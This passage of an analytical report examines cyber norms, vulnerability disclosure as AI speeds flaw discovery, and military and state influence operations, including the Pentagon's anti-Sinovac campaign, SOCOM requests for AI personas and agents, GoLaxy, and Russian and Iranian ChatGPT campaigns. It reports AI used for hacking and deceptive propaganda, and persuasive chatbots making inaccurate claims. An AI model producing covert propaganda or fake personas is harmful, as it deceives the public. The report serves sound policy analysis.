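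International cyber norms barely apply to this campaign. The hackers copied information and are not known to have damaged infrastructure. If the Chinese government directed the campaign, it could also argue that espionage is not an internationally wrongful act. Anthropic's own rules had more effect, because they forbid unauthorized hacking and let the company close the hackers' accounts. The developer of an open-weight model could not have cut off access this way.

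### What the norms changed

Cases in which the norms restrained a military are hard to find. Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid within months of agreeing to them, and both China and the United States have since been linked to operations against infrastructure. Well-documented attacks on computer emergency response teams are rare, possibly because norm (k) prohibits attacks on them. But those teams also have little of value to an attacker, and governments may not disclose intrusions into them.

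A separate agreement from the same year may have had more influence. In September 2015 President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement was narrow, and Obama had threatened sanctions beforehand. Intrusions by suspected Chinese groups then fell sharply for a while. The agreement accounts for only part of this decline, because the security company FireEye found that intrusions had begun to fall a year earlier, around the time the United States charged five Chinese officers and while China was reorganising its armed forces.

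The norms have had a clearer effect on public attribution. When Germany and the Czech Republic accused Russian military intelligence of hacking in May 2024, the EU said such behaviour was contrary to the UN norms. Governments can use the norms to criticise an operation without proving that it broke the law, which helps smaller countries join a statement. The accused government seldom changes its position, but it has to either deny the operation or defend it under norms it has accepted.

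Sanctions do not depend on the norms. The United States created its main power to sanction hackers in April 2015, two months before the experts agreed on the norms. The EU first used its own sanctions powers in July 2020, partly in response to the attacks on Ukraine's grid.

Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that new technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced work on norms. AI is likely to widen this gap in attribution, the area where the norms have helped most. Investigators often identify a group by habits such as its preferred tools and repeated mistakes. If several groups use the same model for most of their work, those habits may become harder to tell apart. A company that hosts the model can partly make up for this because it can see activity across many targets in one place, as Anthropic did.

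### Whether to report a flaw or keep it

Defence and civilian safety conflict most directly when an intelligence agency finds a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has had no days to fix. The agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy or attack, but this leaves its own country's hospitals and companies exposed. Reporting it to the maker would protect everyone who installs the fix, including the agency's foreign targets.

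The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency must submit any flaw it discovers that is new and not publicly known. The National Security Agency runs the secretariat. Other agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department, Homeland Security and the CIA, then have five working days to say whether the flaw concerns them. Officials weigh how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence or military operations. If the agencies cannot agree, a board of their representatives decides by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

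Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in control software that both a mountain rescue service and a foreign army use for their drones. The agency could use the flaw to watch the army's video, but a criminal who found it could ground the rescue service's drones. Homeland Security might argue for telling the software's maker, and the Pentagon for keeping the flaw secret. If the government's review board decides on disclosure, the NSA should normally inform the maker within seven working days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year.

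The charter says that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure does not show how serious the rest were, or how long the agency had used the disclosed flaws before reporting them. For the year to September 2023, American intelligence reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws, but not how many it had kept.

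The process also has a large exception, because an agency need not submit a flaw it has promised a seller or foreign partner to keep secret. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm if someone steals the tool built to exploit it. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before thieves took its hacking tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack, which the United States attributed to North Korea, used the tool to disrupt at least 80 English hospital and health trusts. Many victims had not installed the patch. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time to do so, although some probably still would not have.

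Other governments face the same choice. Britain published a similar process in 2018. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, often before a fix exists. Researchers have found that some of these reports reach China's Ministry of State Security. China can present the rule as responsible reporting under norm (j), but it may also give Chinese hackers new flaws to exploit.

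### How AI changes both options

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people could. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. According to a ProPublica investigation republished in Techdirt's *Vulnerabilities*, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April 2026. A manager told colleagues that engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how quickly flaws are discovered and exploited, and which types people find.

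This makes keeping a flaw less attractive. In a 2017 study of more than 200 zero-days, the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a secret stockpile each year. If that rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw within five years is

1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵ ≈ 25%.

If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would be about 97%. The 50% is an illustration, since nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026. The risk that a rival finds the same flaw may be especially high when a widely available model finds it easily, because the rival can give the same model the same task. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the result as a smaller pool of flaws for government hackers.

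Faster discovery also makes each flaw easier to replace. An agency that can find another way into a foreign network within days loses less by reporting the flaw it has, so AI could lead agencies to disclose more. But an agency could also use each new flaw at once, before anyone repairs it, and argue that a review lasting several weeks is too slow. Both responses make sense, and an agency's choice would depend on how much it values access to a particular target.

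Reporting software flaws has also become harder. Telling the maker about a flaw does not make users safer if the maker already has hundreds of others to repair. The repair can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and AI speeds up that comparison. An agency that reports many flaws at once may therefore expose people whose systems are slow to update.

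The US process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws was not designed for the number that AI can now find. In April 2026, Mythos found almost six times as many serious bugs in Microsoft SharePoint as the US government disclosed in a whole year. Those bugs did not need a government review because Microsoft found them in its own software, but agencies with similar models could soon have far more flaws than a review board can discuss one by one. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change to handle the increase. Michael Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. One possible change would be to disclose flaws in widely used civilian software automatically and have the board review only requests for exceptions.

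The Trump administration has instead concentrated on fixing vulnerabilities. The executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened the following month with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first.

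The order also gave the NSA's director a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. The NSA has experts who can judge which flaws are most dangerous, but it has the same conflict of interest here as in testing AI models. A published rule against using the clearinghouse's reports in offensive operations would give companies more reason to take part.

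### Military and intelligence access in 2026

By the spring of 2026 the NSA had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos. In June, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that tests of the model had found flaws in secret government systems. This use was defensive because the government was looking for weaknesses in its own systems, but the same ability could find flaws in another country's networks.

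The Pentagon's dispute with its AI suppliers did little to limit military hacking. Anthropic's rules would not necessarily have prevented it, because the company's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. The companies that later accepted "all lawful uses" left the matter to the law, which permits most espionage.

China's armed forces are interested in the same ability, as their purchasing notice for a DeepSeek-based cyber training range shows.

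No public document shows that a military has used an AI model to find a zero-day and then kept the flaw for an attack. There is also no public record of how the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process has treated flaws found by AI, or of whether it covers flaws that a supplier's model finds during work for the NSA on a classified network. The process's 2017 charter applies to flaws that the government discovers, which should include flaws found in such work, but it also allows secrecy agreements with private companies. A supplier's contract could determine whether the process applies, but most contracts for classified work remain secret.

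## Commitments against disinformation and military influence operations

Armed forces use the internet to change what people abroad believe, in what they call psychological or influence operations. Some of these operations spread disinformation, meaning deliberately false claims. Most commitments against disinformation bind technology companies rather than governments. The best-documented conflict between such commitments and military practice is a secret American campaign against Chinese vaccines in 2020 and 2021, before generative AI was in wide use.

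### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

In June 2024, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* revealed that soldiers and contractors at an air force base in Tampa, Florida, had posed as ordinary Filipinos on social media. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on Twitter, now X, that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and they centred on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". They attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which reached the Philippines in March 2021 and was the main vaccine available there for about a year.

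US Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version for Muslim audiences. Its posts spread the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denies. X used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts to Central Command and its contractors in Tampa.

The campaign was partly a response to Chinese disinformation. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan. American commanders also feared that Chinese medical aid would draw Southeast Asian governments closer to Beijing. A senior officer involved in the campaign told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

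Two decisions from 2019 made the vaccine campaign possible. Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when running psychological operations against China and Russia. Congress also authorised clandestine influence operations outside areas of active hostilities. Until then, the Pentagon had needed approval from embassy officials in peacetime. At least six senior diplomats objected to the campaign, but they could no longer block it.

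In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that its staff had easily identified the fake accounts, which broke its rules on false identities and COVID misinformation. The military promised to stop posting about COVID but asked Facebook to leave the accounts up, saying that many were used for counterterrorism. The anti-vaccine posts continued. Facebook then complained to President Biden's new National Security Council, which ordered the military in spring 2021 to stop all anti-vaccine messages. Facebook's rules helped end the operation, but only after the company complained to a White House that wanted people vaccinated.

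A Pentagon review later found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done too little to hide where the accounts came from, and that officers had not controlled their contractors well enough. The Pentagon withdrew parts of Esper's order and now requires commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the target country. Its policy also restricts messages aimed at whole populations. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

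The Pentagon has admitted some of this. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document in which American officials told the Philippine government that the military had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy. They said the military stopped its vaccine messages in August 2021, months after the White House's order. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the posts Reuters had quoted, but would not say whether contractors had run the accounts that posted them.

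Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine because of the campaign. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated. Fulcrum, a website on Southeast Asian affairs, says the campaign probably made vaccination harder. But *COVID-19 vaccine brand hesitancy and other challenges to vaccination in the Philippines* notes that confidence in vaccines had already plummeted after an earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine, and that hesitancy was not yet the main barrier because the country still struggled with access and distribution. The fake accounts had only tens of thousands of followers in total. They were probably a minor cause of the low vaccination rate, though in a country of that size even a small effect could have led to deaths.

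People rather than chatbots wrote the posts, so the campaign is little evidence of what AI can do, but it shows how far a government's practice can depart from its stated policy. The US government was condemning Chinese disinformation and, under Biden, promoting vaccination, while its military discouraged Filipinos from taking the main vaccine available to them. Generative AI would reduce the labour that such a campaign needs without changing who has to approve it.

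### What special operations forces have asked for

US Special Operations Command, which oversees much of the military's psychological operations, has looked for AI tools for several years. The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces an early request for deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, images or audio. The command wanted them for influence operations and digital deception, among other uses.

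A more detailed wish list from 2024 included online personas of people who do not exist, with photographs good enough for an identity card and selfie videos with matching backgrounds, according to The Intercept (2024). The fakes were meant to be undetectable to social media algorithms. According to the document, troops would use the personas to gather information from public forums, so the purpose may have been spying as much as propaganda.

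The most ambitious request was for AI agents. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a plan for software that reads online discussions, replies to posts and can "suppress dissenting arguments". The software would also study people who try to discredit the military's messages and write messages to influence each of them. The command wanted to test campaigns on "comprehensive models of entire societies", which would be of little use for the narrower operations favoured by the Pentagon's revised policy. A spokesman replied that humans oversee all such tools and that the operations do not target Americans. The document covers purchases over five to seven years and does not show that the command has bought or used any of this.

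A supplier's contract might not prevent the use of its AI in influence operations. Congress has authorised clandestine influence operations abroad, so an "all lawful uses" clause would probably permit them. OpenAI's published red lines for the Pentagon do not mention propaganda.

### GoLaxy

The Chinese company GoLaxy appears to offer much of what Special Operations Command has asked for. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that two researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, found 399 pages of the company's documents, which first became public in August 2025. GoLaxy grew out of a computing institute at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its main product, the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System", is supposed to collect social media posts, profile users and generate replies tailored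 to each user. The documents also indicate that GoLaxy gathered data on members of the US Congress.

The researchers say GoLaxy has run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and worked with senior military, intelligence and Communist Party bodies, according to Defense One (2025). Defense One also reports that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company. The Record reports that it has nearly 1,000 staff. Much of the evidence comes from GoLaxy's descriptions of itself, and a company seeking government customers has reason to exaggerate its technology and connections. Such arrangements between companies and the state are common in China. A German Marshall Fund (2026) report describes a system in which for-profit firms carry out censorship, surveillance and propaganda for the state.

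### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

OpenAI can see how its customers use ChatGPT, which is better evidence than a sales document. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose accounts the company had closed.

The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora there. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. They also used it for office work such as updating their bosses, as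 Huo (2026) describes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). About a dozen outlets published or republished the articles. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but the comments attracted little attention.

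OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point scale. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* that they were the first campaigns the company had reported as high-impact. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) had found that no such campaign had significantly increased its audience by using the company's services. The higher ratings do not establish that AI caused the later campaigns' greater impact. Much of what the Russian centre published was its employees' own research, and the Iranian articles reached readers because real editors accepted them. The mass commenting, which was the purely automated part, achieved the least.

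### How persuasive AI-written propaganda is

Experiments can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the people and outlets that spread it. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new articles with the same messages. They then surveyed 8,221 Americans.

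| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed with the propaganda's claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's article | 43.5% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3 achieved more than four-fifths of the original articles' effect. When a person improved the instructions and discarded the worst articles, the AI versions did at least as well as the originals. But the participants had to read the text and answered questions right after, whereas real readers can scroll past an article or forget it by the next day.

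*Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines DCWeekly, a fake American news outlet with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other publishers' articles in September 2023. It then published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey of 880 Americans, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The site still relied on people for its most successful stories, such as the false report that President Zelenskyy's associates had bought him two yachts. American politicians repeated a version of that story while Congress was debating aid to Ukraine.

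Conversation seems to persuade people more than articles do. The British AI Security Institute's large chatbot study (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Talking to a chatbot changed people's opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than reading a short message from the same model. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate.

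The same study gives a reason to doubt the value of tailoring messages to individuals, which GoLaxy sells and Special Operations Command wants. Both put a lot of effort into it, but giving the chatbots personal information about each participant added less than one point to their effect. Profiles could still help an operator decide whom to approach. The participants were also paid to have a conversation, while an army's chatbot would first have to get a stranger to answer.

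### Whom the commitments bind

| Commitment | Who is bound | What it means for a military campaign |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation | The platforms and other organisations that sign | Platforms should remove its fake accounts |
| Munich election accord, 2024 | Technology companies | Relevant only to AI fakes about that year's elections |
| UN Global Digital Compact, 2024 | States, politically but not legally | A general promise to promote reliable information |
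| UN principles for information integrity, 2024 | Nobody | A recommendation from the Secretary-General |
| Platform rules | Every account holder | The company can delete the accounts |

The EU's code began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement. Its signatories, which include Google, Meta and TikTok, promise to act against fake accounts, bot networks and malicious deepfakes. Since July 2025 regulators have also used the code as a benchmark under the Digital Services Act, which lets them fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. X left the code in 2023 but must still obey the Act. Neither the code nor the Act puts a duty on defence ministries, and both concern services offered to people in the EU, so they would not have covered posts in Tagalog for Filipinos. Since August 2026 the EU AI Act has required people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose them, but its military exclusion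 exempts armed forces.

Twenty companies signed the Munich accord in February 2024. They agreed to look for, label and respond to realistic AI-generated audio, images and video that misrepresented candidates or misled people about how to vote. The accord applied only to that year's elections and did not cover written posts.

Governments have promised less. In the Global Digital Compact, all UN members agreed to work together for "information integrity", but they set no penalties and no way to verify compliance. The Secretary-General's 2023 policy brief had gone further, proposing that everyone refrain from using disinformation for any purpose, including military goals. In January 2024, nine months before the wish list for fake personas became public, the United States launched a framework aimed at information manipulation by foreign states. In April 2025 the State Department closed the last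 office that did this work, accusing it of censoring Americans, so the retreat had a domestic political motive rather than a military one.

Platform rules are the only commitments here that apply directly to a military as a user. Facebook removed accounts linked to people associated with the French military in 2020 and the US military in 2022. But internal emails that The Intercept published in December 2022 show that Twitter exempted some Central Command accounts from its spam filters in 2017 at the military's request. Facebook also left some military accounts up in 2020 after the Pentagon objected. In both cases, the company enforced its rules less strictly because of military demand, although the rules stayed the same.

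Fakes that algorithms cannot detect would make these rules harder to enforce. However, X identified the Tampa accounts by their connections and browsers, which a better synthetic face would not have hidden.

### What international law allows

The law of armed conflict permits a great deal of deception. Additional Protocol I allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. It prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing their trust in the protection that the law provides.

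An army that clones an enemy commander's voice to order a company away from a bridge is using a ruse. It commits perfidy if it uses the same cloned voice to announce a ceasefire and then shoots the soldiers who leave their trenches. A March 2022 deepfake in which Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms was probably a lawful ruse, since soldiers who surrendered would have kept their legal protection as prisoners.

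These rules did not apply to the vaccine campaign, because the United States was not at war with China or the Philippines. In peacetime the main limit is the principle of non-intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other has a right to decide for itself. Propaganda seldom counts as coercion, since people remain free to ignore it. Britain's attorney general said in 2022 that cyber operations could violate the principle if they coercively prevented essential medical services. But the Philippine government could still offer Sinovac to anyone who wanted it, so the campaign would be a difficult case even on that view.

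Another argument is that false health advice can violate a country's sovereignty by causing physical harm there. Lawyers disagree about this too. Hathaway et al. (2021), in a study of pandemic law, discuss sovereignty under the heading "The (Non-)Rule". Milanovic and Schmitt (2020) discuss a state's due diligence duty to act against hostile operations that target other countries. If a government has to stop private hackers from harming another country, it can hardly be free to cause the same harm itself.

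Human rights law contains a narrow ban on propaganda. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit "any propaganda for war". The UN committee that monitors the treaty applies this to propaganda for aggression, so it would not cover lies about a vaccine. The United States and several European countries have entered reservations to the article. Russia has no reservation, but its state television has campaigned for the invasion of Ukraine.

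The rule most relevant to the vaccine campaign comes from a different treaty, on economic and social rights. Its monitoring committee said in 2000 that states should not intentionally misrepresent health information. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Even for states that have ratified it, it is debatable how far their duties extend to people in other countries.

### The case for deception and the reply

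Deceiving an enemy can save lives on both sides, because an army that surprises its opponent may need less force. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he would not be very worried if foreign soldiers expected a helicopter raid on Wednesday when the raid was actually coming by boat on Tuesday. Few critics of military propaganda object to such deception.

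The argument for covert messages to civilians is that rivals already send them. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that often works for the Pentagon, says that China and Russia run large-scale AI-enabled campaigns and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. A democracy that answers each false story through press officers will usually be late. Heidy Khlaaf replies that offensive and defensive uses of this technology are "two sides of the same coin", so a tool bought to counter propaganda can also produce it. Marcellino's argument supports faster replies more than it supports lying. The United States could have rebutted the story about the American soldier in Wuhan with the truth, and the posts about pork in vaccines did not rebut that story or any other.

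Exposing an operation can also do damage long after it ends. The CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. When this came out, people turned against an unrelated polio campaign and attacked health workers, and polio re-emerged. Doubts about one vaccine often spread to others, so the Pentagon's posts may have undermined trust in the American vaccines that reached the Philippines later. Think Global Health notes that the United States had long paid for health programmes in the Philippines, including HIV work, that depend on the same trust.

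Daniel Byman, a professor at Georgetown University, adds that Americans may come to distrust their own government if it deceives people elsewhere. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, argued in 2023 that the charge of hypocrisy deserves closer analysis. A government can oppose deepfakes in elections and use them against enemy troops without contradiction, but this defence is much weaker if the government creates fake civilians on public websites.

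The United States may also gain little in return. The Central Command network that researchers exposed in 2022 had attracted little engagement on Twitter or Facebook. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, expects AI to make such campaigns "stupider", because officers who know little about a country will rely on a model that gives the answers they want. Defenders can fairly object that successful operations stay secret, so the public record contains mostly failures. The persuasion experiments also suggest that newer models could do better than Central Command's accounts did.

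Armed forces are also vulnerable to these tools. In August 2026 an American special operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). A fake video of an attack could lead a government to retaliate before anyone had checked whether it was real.

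The Pentagon's revised rules partly separate battlefield deception from propaganda aimed at whole populations. But the rules are internal, so the department could loosen them in secret, as Esper did in 2019. Congress could make them harder to undo by requiring an ambassador's consent by law, though this would slow replies to foreign propaganda.
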